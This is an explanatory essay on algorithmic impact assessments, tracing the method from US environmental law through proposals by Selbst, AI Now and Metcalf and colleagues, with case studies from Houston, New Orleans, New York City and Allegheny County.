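# Algorithmic impact assessments before deployment

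## What an impact assessment is and where the idea came from

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented evaluation of how an automated system is likely to affect people. An organisation begins it before putting the system to use. The method comes from United States environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of a major project before approving it. Governments and companies later applied the method to privacy, data protection and human rights. In 2017 and 2018, American researchers proposed applying it to software that public bodies use to make decisions about people. Canada's federal government now requires a version of it, a scored questionnaire.

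### Systems that agencies could not explain

Such software is usually called an automated decision system. The term covers programs that make decisions about people and programs that only help officials make them, together with the data and human practices around the program. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a framework from the AI Now Institute, defines the term this broadly because bias can come from the people who interpret a program's output as much as from its design. The definition still excludes some software that officials use, such as a spell-checker run over the notes of an important meeting.

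A reoffending risk score is a software estimate, based on facts about a defendant, of how likely that person is to commit another crime. A judge may consult it when passing sentence. The system includes people as well as software, because police and court staff influence the inputs and the judge decides how much weight to give the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the practice in *State v. Loomis* (2016), where the score was one factor in the sentence but did not determine it.

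The second example is EVAAS, a program that Houston's school district licensed from the software company SAS and used to judge teachers between 2011 and 2015. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the program compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. It then divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted the teacher into one of five bands. A teacher at −2.01 landed in the bottom band and a teacher at −1.99 did not, although the difference was statistically meaningless. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

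Nobody in Houston could check the scores. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers, and the district neither audited the results nor hired anyone else to. An expert for the teachers' union had far more access to the code than any teacher but still could not reproduce the scores. To correct a mistake in one teacher's data, the district had to pay SAS to run the whole analysis again, which might change everyone else's score. The court let the teachers pursue their claim that they had no fair means of contesting a dismissal. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The district then settled, agreeing to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not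 to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

Agencies could not explain their systems partly because of trade secrecy and partly because of how they acquired them. Some systems never went through ordinary purchasing. Reisman and colleagues recount that the data company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst (2018) argued in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* that a police department concerned only with crime control has little incentive to spend money finding out whether its software discriminates.

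### How an assessment works

An impact assessment requires someone to write down the explanation before the decision is made. It is modeled on the environmental impact statement, the report that a US federal agency must publish on a major project's environmental effects. One recent statement concerned the Uinta Basin Railway, a line of about 88 miles that a coalition of Utah counties wanted to build. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a case comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes its history.

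The assessor first describes the proposed action. The railway would link an oil-rich basin to the national network, so that crude oil could travel by train instead of by truck over high mountain passes. The assessor then predicts the project's effects, which always means comparing the world with the project to the world without it. To assess the effect on a river, for instance, the assessor estimates the likely level of pollutants with the railway and compares it with the level expected without the railway. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) observe that this makes an assessment as much a thought experiment as a measurement, because nobody can observe the world without the project.

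There is often little evidence for such a prediction. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that agencies must describe environmental impacts even under substantial uncertainty, but that NEPA does not require them to analyse the worst case. The Court deferred to a regulation that requires an agency lacking information to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the likely harm using generally accepted methods.

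The federal regulations, as Selbst quoted them in 2017, required agencies to rigorously explore all reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and to give each one substantial treatment. Agencies also had to name their preferred option and include measures to reduce the damage.

Finally, the agency publishes its work and takes comments. For the railway, the Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new lines, held six public meetings and received over 1,900 comments. Its August 2021 statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, though Justice Sonia Sotomayor later pointed out that the report itself took up 600 of them and the rest was supporting material and replies to comments. The Board had already conditionally approved the railway in January 2021.

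### The role of the courts

NEPA requires no more than this. An agency that has described the damage properly may still choose the most damaging option on its list. The Supreme Court has called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", as quoted in the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

The procedure got its force largely from the threat of a lawsuit. According to *A relationship and not a thing* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2022), opponents of a project usually argue that the statement ignored significant effects, that it measured them by inadequate methods, or that the agency should have preferred a less harmful design. Judges ask whether the agency followed the proper procedure for assessing the science, and seldom try to settle the science themselves. If the agency did not follow the procedure, they can cancel the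 approval and make the agency redo the work.

Commentators on both sides of this litigation trace its strength to the lower federal courts rather than the Supreme Court. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which opposes the litigation, blames certain lower federal courts for turning a procedural duty into a weapon against infrastructure, and notes that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge. Glicksman takes the other side in an essay on the same case, but also finds that the Court has always read the Act narrowly. The literature that Selbst reviews is split on NEPA's results. Some scholars credit it with making environmental concerns a routine part of agencies' work and with steering officials away from the worst options. Others call it slow, expensive and toothless, and complain that an impact statement is not updated once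 the agency has issued it.

The railway became the test of how closely courts may examine an impact assessment. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, cancelled the Board's approval. The Board had mentioned that the drilling and refining made possible by the line could raise national greenhouse gas emissions by up to 0.8%, but the court ruled that it had not properly considered those effects. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none on 29 May 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

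The decision changed court review in three ways. Judges must now defer substantially to an agency's reasonable choices about how detailed a statement should be and which effects and alternatives it should cover. Agencies need not analyse the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even when those effects are foreseeable. And courts may overturn an approval because of a flawed statement only if there is reason to think that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. Sotomayor and two colleagues reached the same result on the narrower ground that the Board could not lawfully have rejected the railway because of the oil it would carry, so studying the oil could not have affected its decision.

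The *National Environmental Policy Act* comment finds the majority's reasoning thin. The Court accepted that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law, which judges normally decide, but within a few sentences it treated the adequacy of a statement as a matter for the agency's discretion. Lower courts still sometimes refuse to defer. A commentary on Mondaq describes a trial judge who did so when an agency had ignored a key issue, though its author is not confident that the ruling would survive an appeal.

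### Who answers to whom

Writers on algorithms usually discuss these arrangements in terms borrowed from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Metcalf and colleagues identify five parts in this definition: the actor, the forum, the relationship between them, the criteria for judging the actor's account, and the consequences.

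In the railway case, the Board had two roles. It was the forum for the counties, which had to justify their plan to the Board, and it could approve or refuse. But the Board was also responsible for the environmental statement, and for that document it was the actor and the D.C. Circuit was the forum. The case reached the court through a lawsuit by environmental groups and Eagle County, a Colorado county through which more oil would pass. The judges took their criteria from NEPA, and the consequence was the loss of the approval. *Seven County* did not change the actor or the forum, but it loosened the criteria and made the consequence less likely.

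The people who sent in comments don't fit this scheme well, because they could question the Board but had no power to judge it. In their 2022 paper, Metcalf and colleagues therefore add the public as a third party that holds the forum itself to account, mainly through the courts. But a plaintiff in a US federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and courts have often found that data errors and privacy breaches don't meet that standard.

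Other kinds of assessment assign these roles differently. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) compared five kinds in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* and found the same ten components in each, from the event that triggers an assessment to the redress that follows harm. The three that matter most for accountability in Bovens's sense are who writes the assessment, who sees it, and who can demand changes.

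| Type | Who writes it | Who sees it | Who can demand changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental (US) | The federal agency deciding on the project | The public, which can comment | The agency, under its licensing powers; courts can send the statement back |
| Privacy (US government) | The agency building or buying the system | The public, where publication is practicable | The same agency |
| Data protection (EU) | The organisation using the data | The regulator, in high-risk cases | The regulator |
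| Human rights | Experts whom the company hires | Usually only the company | The company |

NEPA produces information about a project, but an agency's power to refuse the project or attach conditions comes from whatever other statute the agency administers. Metcalf and colleagues conflate the two when they write that NEPA itself empowers agencies to demand changes from developers.

A US agency that assesses its own privacy risks also decides whether its assessment is adequate. It may face penalties under other laws if personal data leak, but it does not need an outside body's approval beforehand. Under the European Union's data protection law, companies and public bodies must assess any use of personal data that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and must consult an outside regulator if they find that it does. The weakness of this system is that the people whose data are at stake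 do not normally see the assessment.

Human rights assessments have the least outside oversight. Companies typically commission them after something has gone wrong and then decide for themselves which findings to act on. Facebook's 2018 assessment of its role in Myanmar was unusual because it was made public. The public is poorly placed to question a report it never receives, although defenders argue that boycotts and bad publicity keep companies honest, and Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, accepts that the general public can act as a forum. An organisation that acts as its own forum can also end up deciding what counts as an "impact", and its definition may not match the harm that people suffer.

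### Selbst's proposal for the police

Selbst, who circulated drafts of his article in 2017, applied the environmental model to predictive policing software, which forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. He had reason to doubt that departments understood the software they were buying. Two rigorous evaluations, in Chicago and in Shreveport, Louisiana, had found no benefit over traditional policing, and forecasts from past crime records can send more officers to neighbourhoods they already police heavily. Under his proposal, a department would have to publish an "algorithmic impact statement" and invite public comment on it before adopting such a tool.

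Selbst argued that five of the six requirements in the federal environmental regulations could carry over directly. The exception was the duty to consider alternatives outside the agency's jurisdiction, which makes little sense for a police force. The department would explain its design choices and measure how well each reasonable alternative worked and how unequally it affected different racial groups. It would not have to explain why the software produced those differences, which might be impossible. The option of buying nothing mattered most to Selbst, because considering it requires comparing the software with existing police practice, which may itself discriminate. He wanted the assessment done first to keep that option open, since a department that has already committed money will only consider how to go ahead.

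Selbst wanted the procedure to produce knowledge that nobody otherwise had an incentive to produce. He did not expect it to stop a department that was determined to discriminate. AI Now's 2018 framework, which cites his work, extended the idea to public agencies in general. Selbst also thought that some departments would resist, so the scheme needed the threat of litigation over "unreasonably skimpy" statements. He was writing before *Seven County*, and a legislature that copied NEPA's wording today would probably import the Court's deference too, unless it wrote a stricter standard of review into the law.

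## AI Now's 2018 proposal for public agencies

Selbst had proposed a procedure for police departments. In April 2018 Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute proposed a similar one for every public agency that uses automated decision systems, and they gave outside researchers a central part in it. AI Now had already called on core public agencies to stop using unaudited software.

### The argument for the framework

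People cannot have an informed debate about whether a government should use a system if they do not know it exists. In 2018 few American agencies had an explicit duty to disclose their systems, so the public relied on journalists, researchers and requests for public records. Records requests often failed because neither side knew what to ask for. When a University of Maryland class asked all fifty states about software that scores criminal defendants, the replies varied so much that the students struggled to compare them. The students had to explain to some agencies what such software was.

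Reisman and colleagues set four policy goals. Agencies should tell the public which systems significantly affect people's lives. They should develop enough expertise to evaluate the systems they build or buy. Outside researchers should have a continuing opportunity to audit the systems, using methods that can detect problems. The public should be able to respond to an agency's plans and, if necessary, dispute them.

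Agencies would also benefit from the assessments. To write one, staff must learn how their own system works, which Houston's school district never did with EVAAS. A published list of systems would let people ask for specific records instead of sending broad requests that take up staff time. Vendors that allow scrutiny would have an advantage over those that refuse it. Reisman and colleagues thought the procedure would help communities judge where, if anywhere, a system was acceptable, though they did not expect it to solve every problem.

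### What happened in New Orleans

AI Now's main cautionary example is the software that Palantir gave to the New Orleans police. Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed the agreement on 23 February 2012, according to an investigation by Type Investigations (2018). Similar software can cost a police force millions of dollars a year. Because Palantir provided the software as philanthropy, the agreement never went through public procurement, and the mayor's office told Government Technology that the agreement did not need the council's approval because no money changed hands. The council's president and the chair of its criminal justice committee learned of the programme from reporters six years later.

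An analyst would enter a nickname, an address or part of a licence plate, and the software would link people, places, cars and weapons across police databases. The police used these links to list about 3,900 people as being at the highest risk of involvement in gun violence, because each was linked to someone who had shot another person or been shot. The city then called some of them in to meetings, where officials threatened them with full prosecution if they reoffended and offered job training and other help if they cooperated. Of the 308 people who attended between October 2012 and March 2017, 32 found work through the programme, and police detained 50 afterwards.

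There is little evidence that the programme reduced violence. Homicides fell across the city when the meetings began, but an evaluation found no statistically significant fall at that time in the neighbourhoods the programme targeted. The two evaluators had helped design the gang database that fed Palantir's software, but they did not know that the police were using it for forecasts.

Palantir disputed parts of this account. *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing* (Stanley, 2018), an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, quotes a company employee who denied that the work ever involved statistical models, machine learning or AI. The police said their "gang member scorecard" was an ordinary spreadsheet that they had never used, but admitted keeping a risk assessment database that covered about 1% of the city's population.

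Two weeks after the investigation appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement, which had lapsed that February. Reisman and colleagues present this as a political backlash that an earlier assessment might have prevented. According to the ACLU analysis, however, the mayor's office said the reason was that the police no longer used the technology in their daily work.

### The procedure, step by step

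An agency first publishes its definition of "automated decision system", even if it believes it has no such systems, so that outsiders can judge whether the definition is reasonable. It may borrow the definition from another agency. For criminal justice agencies, Reisman and colleagues suggest wording that covers tools that evaluate a defendant's risk of reoffending. That wording would have fitted New Orleans badly, because the list there included likely victims, and people got onto it through their connections rather than as defendants. A department that wanted to avoid scrutiny could also have limited its definition to statistical models and AI, then said it had neither.

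The agency then discloses each system it has or plans to acquire, with its purpose, its reach, the rules for its use and the timetable. This step would have revealed the New Orleans programme, provided that the department's definition covered it. The duty applies however the agency gets the system, so a donation would have counted. The programme was not strictly secret, since Palantir and city officials mentioned it from time to time and Stanley had heard a presentation about it at a data conference. Formal notice still matters because council members do not go to such conferences.

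The agency then does its own assessment. Staff look for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, say how they will deal with what they find, and explain why the system will do those communities more good than harm. They write a detailed version for experts and a plain summary for everyone else. In New Orleans, staff would have had to consider the cards on which officers recorded encounters with residents, including encounters that led to no arrest. Officers filled in more than 70,000 of these cards in 2011 and 2012, when their chief used them to measure performance. Stanley expects such records to have a heavy racial bias. Software that searches for connections will find more of them among people the police stop often.

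The agency publishes the assessment together with a plan for giving outside researchers access to the system. The public then comments on the documents, either one at a time or all at once. Defence lawyers in New Orleans would have had questions about Palantir's analysis, which several had never seen in the evidence prosecutors handed over. Prosecutors would normally have to disclose such material if the police had used it in an investigation.

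People can go to an oversight body or to court if the agency does not fix the problems they raise. They might argue that the agency failed to disclose a system, assessed it inadequately or let a vendor withhold too much as trade secrets. Reisman and colleagues want a challenge to be able to stop a system that fails to benefit the affected communities, which goes further than NEPA. They do not specify how closely a judge should examine an assessment, the question that decided the Uinta Basin railway case.

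A right to challenge would have mattered a great deal in New Orleans, where the council had no power over police contracts. Without that right, the mayor could have signed a contract regardless of the public comments. The ACLU favours a stricter rule that bars police from acquiring surveillance technology until elected representatives approve it. Santa Clara County in California adopted such a law in 2016.

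Finally, the agency repeats the assessment regularly, for example every two years, with new periods for comment and challenge. If nothing important has changed, it only needs to make small updates. New Orleans extended its agreement with Palantir three times. The city held eight group meetings from 2012 to 2014 but only three in the next three years, while the police kept using the software. A repeat assessment would have forced the department to explain why it still needed the software when the city had largely stopped offering help.

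### Why the assessment comes before the contract

Reisman and colleagues take New York City's purchasing process as their model. An agency identifies a need, invites bids, holds a competition and chooses a vendor, then negotiates and signs a contract. Until it signs, it can demand test results, insist on access for researchers or decline the contract. Afterwards it depends on the vendor's goodwill, as Houston's school district did with SAS.

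Purchasing rules alone would miss many systems. Seattle's police acquired a surveillance drone through a federal grant, and police in New York and Los Angeles bought surveillance technology with money from private police foundations. The framework therefore requires an assessment before any system goes into use, whether or not the agency has bought it.

### What researchers would be able to see

Most people have neither the time nor the skill to test a government's software, and many faults do not show up in a single case. Reisman and colleagues compare the second problem with New York's "stop and frisk" policing, where an explanation of one stop would not have revealed that more than 80% of the people stopped were Black or Latino men. They therefore want qualified researchers and auditors from many disciplines to examine how a system treats whole groups.

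These researchers would often not need the source code. For many systems they could work from the inputs, the outputs and simple information about the algorithm, though the agency would often have to add the training data or a record of past decisions. In New Orleans, for example, they could have tested the claim, made at a Palantir conference in 2014 by the analyst who ran the programme, that it could identify 30–40% of shooting victims. A researcher would need only the list as it stood on a given date and the names of everyone shot after that date. The later shootings are essential because the police had built the list from the shootings of 2011 to 2013, and any list will seem accurate when tested against the events used to make it. The same records would show how many people on the list never came near a shooting.

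The agency would work out the terms of access with researchers and residents during the comment period. It would keep a public log of who received access and on what basis. Affected communities could suggest researchers they trusted and would have a say in what the researchers investigated. The researchers would publish their findings openly, after a delay if necessary, and submit them to peer review.

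Outside researchers normally get access to a system only after deployment. Reisman and colleagues suggest granting it quickly, for example within six months, and continuing it for as long as the agency uses the system, because both the software and its surroundings change. Researchers who think that the agency's own assessment is inadequate, or that it has ignored a particular risk, can ask during the comment period to examine the system earlier. Normally, though, a system could affect people for months before any outsider tests it. The check before deployment therefore consists mainly of the agency's own assessment and any faults the public can find by reading it.

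### Difficulties and proposed answers

An agency that defines "automated decision system" too broadly will have to do a lot of paperwork for harmless office software, while too narrow a definition can leave out the systems that assign children to schools or allocate housing. Borrowed definitions also have gaps. The European Union's data protection law defines profiling as the evaluation of individuals, which would exclude software that forecasts crime by location. Reisman and colleagues propose that each agency write a definition suited to its own work, publish it for comment and revise it regularly. Because the agency has the most to gain from a narrow definition, this proposal depends on the public's right to challenge the agency's draft.

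AI Now is firmer on trade secrecy. It accepts that a vendor may have some code worth protecting, but argues that a system's existence, its purpose and the results of the agency's assessment are unlikely to be commercial secrets. It says agencies should at least require vendors to waive secrecy over information about testing, performance and unequal effects on different groups. In its view, a vendor that refuses outside review has shown that its product conflicts with public accountability. The AI Now Institute (2019) later told New York City officials that vendors often made sweeping claims of secrecy without evidence that an inspection would hurt them competitively. A secrecy waiver would have helped the Houston teachers check their scores.

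Some harms are hard to predict because they concern culture and status. Research on biased software has focused on allocative harms, in which a system denies a group resources or opportunities, as when a lender refuses mortgages to everyone in one postal district. A representational harm reinforces a group's subordinate position, even if nobody is denied a loan or a job. Reisman and colleagues cite Google's photo software, which labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They admit that assessors often notice only the effects on the dominant culture. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the assessors of a highway's environmental impact failed to anticipate that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and the residents won a multi-million-dollar settlement.

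Reisman and colleagues rely on public notice and comment to catch such harms. But federal environmental statements already go out for public comment, and judging from Corpus Christi, that does not seem to be enough. As a second safeguard, they propose that the agency approach affected communities during its own assessment, before the formal comment period opens. This looks more promising because it does not depend on residents noticing an official announcement.

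The last difficulty is deciding who audits the software and who pays for it. If outside researchers and community groups must test government software without pay, the procedure becomes what the framework calls an "unfunded tax" on them. In-house auditors are paid, but they may come to share the interests of the agency that employs them. Possible solutions include money for outside auditors, an independent oversight office like an inspector general's, and community boards that review research proposals. All of these need a legislature willing to fund them.

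### The New York City task force

New York City had an early chance to try these ideas. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a critical history that AI Now published with a coalition of advocates, describes how the city's law lost most of its content before it passed. In August 2017 the councilman James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of systems used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that this would create security risks and help people game the systems. A later draft replaced the source code requirement with a public list of systems. By December negotiators had removed every disclosure requirement, and the council voted 47–0 for a task force to study the subject and make recommendations.

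Meredith Whittaker, who wrote AI Now's framework with three others, joined the task force in May 2018. Its members spent most of the following autumn and winter debating what an automated decision system was. At a council hearing in April 2019, the chairs admitted that the task force had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any city systems. The city did not intend to give the task force a list of its systems. A week after the hearing, AI Now published its own list, compiled from press reports and public documents.

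The final report by the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) explains the deadlock. The law covered any computerised algorithm that helps someone make a decision, which might include a spreadsheet that adds up a column. Some members wanted to keep the wording broad to avoid missing anything important, while others thought it would make their recommendations unworkable. Both sides had a point, since the New Orleans police had described their scorecard as a spreadsheet of this kind. The members settled for a scheme for ranking systems by priority. They eventually examined four systems, after a legal review. They postponed the problem of proprietary software and disagreed about whether a new central office should have enforcement powers.

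The task force recommended parts of AI Now's procedure. It advised that agencies report on their most important systems and check them for unequal effects, and that the city publish the reports where the law allowed. Agencies could bring in outside experts, but researchers gained no right of access, and the law did not require the city to follow any of the recommendations. New York therefore never tested the framework, but its experience supports AI Now's rule that each agency defines its own systems, because the task force's twenty members could not write a single definition for the whole city government.

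Mayor Bill de Blasio released the report in November 2019 and created the post of algorithms management and policy officer. Rashida Richardson, AI Now's director of policy research, dismissed the post as a way for the city to appear to have acted, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Human Rights Watch (2019) pointed out that the new oversight exempted the police's investigative tools, which might well have included a programme like the one in New Orleans.

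The city cut the post in 2022, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025), although the council later required agencies to list their systems every year. In November 2025 the council voted 48–0 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office would assess the risks of agencies' tools before deployment, take comments and complaints from the public, and order corrective action, according to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The summary includes no right of access for outside researchers. A lawyer at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, an advocacy group, complained that the legislation set no standards for using the tools or criteria for auditing them. In August 2026 the state comptroller found that the city had only partially carried out recommendations from 2023 on its use of AI, as McDonough reports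 in *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

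## Who decides what counts as an impact

New York's council voted to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office will need criteria for auditing software, and those criteria will determine which harms it notices. Metcalf and colleagues (2021) argue that the choice of criteria can undermine an assessment before anyone has tested the software.

### The argument

The argument runs as follows:

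1. An assessment does not measure harm directly. It measures impacts, which are categories or quantities that stand in for harm.
2. The choice of impacts depends on who must report to whom, and on who has the power to demand changes.
3. An assessment can therefore satisfy its own measures and still miss the harm.

Environmental assessors have good reason to measure stand-ins for harm, since harm itself depends on people's circumstances and officials need measures they can compare across projects. They estimate the pollutants in a river, for example, although the harm to people is illness or inedible crops. Connecting the two takes several kinds of expertise. A chemist can trace a toxin through groundwater, a doctor knows what it does to the body, and a developmental psychologist knows how it affects children's learning. A mistake at any step can hide the harm. Regulators once permitted levels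 of lead exposure that researchers later found to damage children's thinking and behaviour, so a project that stayed within the limit would have looked safe.

With software, the companies and agencies under scrutiny influence which impacts are assessed. Much American research on biased algorithms compares the groups that employment discrimination law protects, partly because companies want to limit their liability and agencies want to demonstrate compliance. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, a longer report by the same researchers, uses hiring software to distinguish impacts from harms. The impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. German journalists tested software that scores job applicants' personalities from video and found that adding a bookcase to the background significantly changed the scores, as Metcalf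 and colleagues recount in their 2022 paper. If the bookcase distorts men's and women's scores equally, comparing error rates will not reveal the problem, even though applicants can still be unfairly excluded.

Software can also do harm while working as its makers intended. Accurate face recognition, for example, can frighten people away from a protest. An accuracy test would not reveal that harm, though it may catch errors that could lead police to arrest the wrong person.

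Metcalf and colleagues call impacts "constructed" because people decide how to define and measure them, not because the harms are imaginary. Officials choose where to draw a poverty line, for example, but that choice does not make the hunger of people below it any less real. The argument depends on harms being real, because a measure can only miss harms that exist.

### The Allegheny child welfare score

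The main example in the 2021 paper is a risk score for children. In 2015 the child welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, invited proposals for software to help its screeners decide which reports of abuse needed an investigation in person. The software that the county adopted drew on public records about mental health, criminal justice, education and earlier contact with the office, sometimes for several generations of a family. It predicted how likely someone was to report the child again if the screeners took no action, and how likely the child was to end up in foster care if they opened an investigation.

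The political scientist Virginia Eubanks pointed out that neither prediction is about maltreatment itself. A child whose parents beat her can look safe in the data because the office never hears about her, while another looks endangered because a neighbour keeps phoning the office out of spite. Removal from home is also an awkward measure because the software treats it as a sign that the child was in danger, even when officials separated the family by mistake and the removal itself was the harm.

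Eubanks also argued that the model's definition of maltreatment introduced more racial bias than anything else. Suppose two families treat their children identically, but teachers and neighbours report one family twice as often. The software learns to predict more reports about families like that one and gives them higher scores. Screeners then send more investigators to them, and the investigations create more records for the software to learn from. The office hid the score from its investigators so that it could not sway their findings. That removed one source of circularity, but the score still influenced which families they investigated.

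No law required the county to do an algorithmic impact assessment, but outside experts examined the software's technical, ethical and social aspects. An assessor who accepted the two predictions as the right targets would have checked how often they came true. The software could have passed that test while missing children whom nobody reported.

The county needed a stand-in for maltreatment because it had no direct record of it. A decision to remove a child follows an investigation, so it presumably carries some information about danger. The criticism is strongest against treating such decisions as a neutral record of abuse. An assessor could compare the scores with records that the child welfare office did not create, such as hospital admissions for injuries, though those records would have different gaps.

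### How organisations come to define their own compliance

Facebook's human rights assessment in Myanmar missed the harm in a different way. The consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assessed the company's effects on a standard list of rights. Under the right to security, for instance, it reported that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. By then about 650,000 Rohingya refugees had fled to Bangladesh, and the UN's human rights chief strongly suspected acts of genocide. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the assessment never mentioned the refugee crisis and mentioned genocide only twice, both times when describing what Facebook had done or could do to help.

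Facebook was both the actor accounting for its conduct and the forum judging it. After the assessment and public pressure, it removed accounts linked to Myanmar's military, including the commander-in-chief's, but no outside body could require it to do more.

A law that makes assessments compulsory may not solve this problem. The scholars Lauren Edelman and Shauhin Talesh use the term "legal endogeneity" for the way organisations come to define what a law requires of them. Legislators leave the wording vague, and managers want discretion over how to comply. Imagine a law that tells makers of hiring software to assess its "significant impacts" on applicants. One company's lawyers decide that this means comparing error rates between men and women. Other companies copy them, and a regulator with no measure of its own accepts the comparison. Nobody has broken the law, but the companies have decided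 what it requires. In the worst case, a company does no more than tick a box to confirm that it has done an assessment.

Public bodies can do the same when they write their own definition of an automated decision system, as AI Now proposed.

### The assessor's regress

Even an honest organisation has trouble knowing when its assessment is complete. To check whether the assessment found all the likely harms, it needs a list of them, but its list came from the assessment. Metcalf and colleagues call this circle the "assessor's regress". They model it on a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins found in science, where researchers trust a result because it came from a good instrument and trust the instrument because it gives good results.

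People also learn about harms from complaints, journalists and the record of similar systems, independently of the organisation's own assessment. But most of this evidence arrives after people have started using a system, so the problem of relying on the organisation's assessment is worst before deployment, when the assessment is supposed to help most.

Metcalf and colleagues propose deciding by consensus what counts as an impact. Regulators alone lack the research and the contact with communities to write an adequate list. Companies know their software but have reasons to stop looking for impacts. Independent experts often cannot see the design documents, and people who live with a system know its effects but cannot inspect or change it. Together these groups might know enough, but they would also need to take their findings to a forum with the power to order changes.

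Outsiders sometimes succeed without such a forum. Joy Buolamwini's Gender Shades project found that commercial face recognition was least accurate for women with dark skin. In a follow-up a year later, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found significantly less bias in the products the project had audited than in products it had not. Publicity worked there, but only because the companies cared about their reputations and researchers could test the products from outside. A parent in Allegheny County, by contrast, could not run test cases through the child welfare score.

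Consensus is also a limited test of completeness, because everyone involved can agree and still be wrong. Metcalf and colleagues concede that nobody can be certain of having found every harm, so they are offering a fair way to stop looking. That is a reasonable aim, but it matters what happens when the parties disagree.

The paper offers little guidance on who decides what counts as an impact. It holds that a regulator cannot decide by decree what an assessment should cover, and also that only a legitimate forum can end the regress over who decides. These claims are compatible if the forum hears everyone first and then rules on what they dispute, but the paper sets no deadline and no rule for breaking a deadlock. A deadlock rule matters because it affects how people negotiate. New York's task force could not agree on a definition, and the city kept using its software in the meantime. If a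 developer may deploy a system without agreement, it gains from delay, but if it may not, any participant can block the system, even with a weak objection. Giving the forum the final decision avoids both problems, but somebody then has to be able to challenge what it counts as an impact.

### Ten choices in designing an assessment

*Assembling Accountability* treats the ten components common to existing assessments as choices for designers. The right-hand column below shows how they apply to a score like Allegheny's.

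| Component | What designers must settle | A child welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | What gives the assessment authority | A state law that requires it |
| Actor and forum | Who answers to whom | The county office answers to an outside regulator |
| Catalysing event | What triggers it | The county's call for proposals |
| Time frame | When it takes place | Before screeners see a score, and again during use |
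| Public access | Who can read it | Families, their lawyers and researchers |
| Public consultation | Whose views assessors seek | Parents whom the office has investigated, and former foster children |
| Method | How assessors predict effects | Tests on past cases, and interviews |
| Assessors | Who does the work | Experts independent of the office and the regulator |
| Impacts | What assessors measure | Missed injuries and needless investigations, by group |
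| Harms and redress | What people may suffer, and the remedy | A needless separation, and a quick appeal |

Data & Society does not recommend one arrangement for every system, because it expects the right choices to differ between fields. It is more definite about what goes wrong. An assessment can come too early, before developers have settled the important features, or too late to change them. A forum may be independent but powerless. A public document may be too technical for most people to use. Officials may consult residents without paying them for the work or acting on what they say.

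These choices also affect one another. If parents in Allegheny County helped choose the measures, they would probably want to count needless investigations, which an office worried about missed abuse might leave out. The report therefore treats the list of impacts as something the participants work out together, rather than a form a regulator can fill in beforehand.

### Giving the public a way into court

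Metcalf and colleagues (2022) propose a role for the public in court modeled on US environmental law. People who oppose a private development usually sue the agency that accepted the environmental assessment, because a case against the company would require proof of more direct, material harm. Under the proposal, developers would submit algorithmic impact assessments to a federal agency, and people could sue the agency for accepting an inadequate one. The public would also have a right to read about a system's purpose, its limits, its measures of fairness and how well it works in practice.

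Lawsuits have widened the definition of an impact before. Developers had long put polluting projects in poor neighbourhoods that were already polluted, and environmental assessments did not consider this pattern. Residents and campaigners sued, public concern grew, and eventually a president ordered agencies to consider the pattern. A later president can revoke such an order, but the campaigners had changed what assessors measured without first getting everyone to agree.

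Suing over software is harder, partly because plaintiffs cannot see how it works. In *Newman v. Google*, Black video makers claimed that YouTube had restricted their videos because of their race. As evidence, they said that the researcher Timnit Gebru had lost her job at Google for complaining about biased filtering tools. The court answered that it had no way of knowing whether YouTube used the same tools. Metcalf and colleagues present the case as an example of how hard it is to obtain standing, the right to bring a case. But by their own account, the discrimination claim failed for lack of evidence of intent, and the free speech claim failed because YouTube is not part of the state. Better documentation might have helped with the discrimination claim, but easier standing would not have helped with either.

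A new law could give people a right to a proper assessment, but a breach of that right would not by itself count as the concrete injury that federal courts require. Someone who lives beside a polluted river can often show such an injury, but a job applicant rejected by software may not even know that the employer used it. A plaintiff who did get into federal court might still face the deference to agency choices that decided the Uinta Basin railway case. State courts may be more promising, since privacy laws in California and Illinois already allow residents to sue over some harms from data and software.

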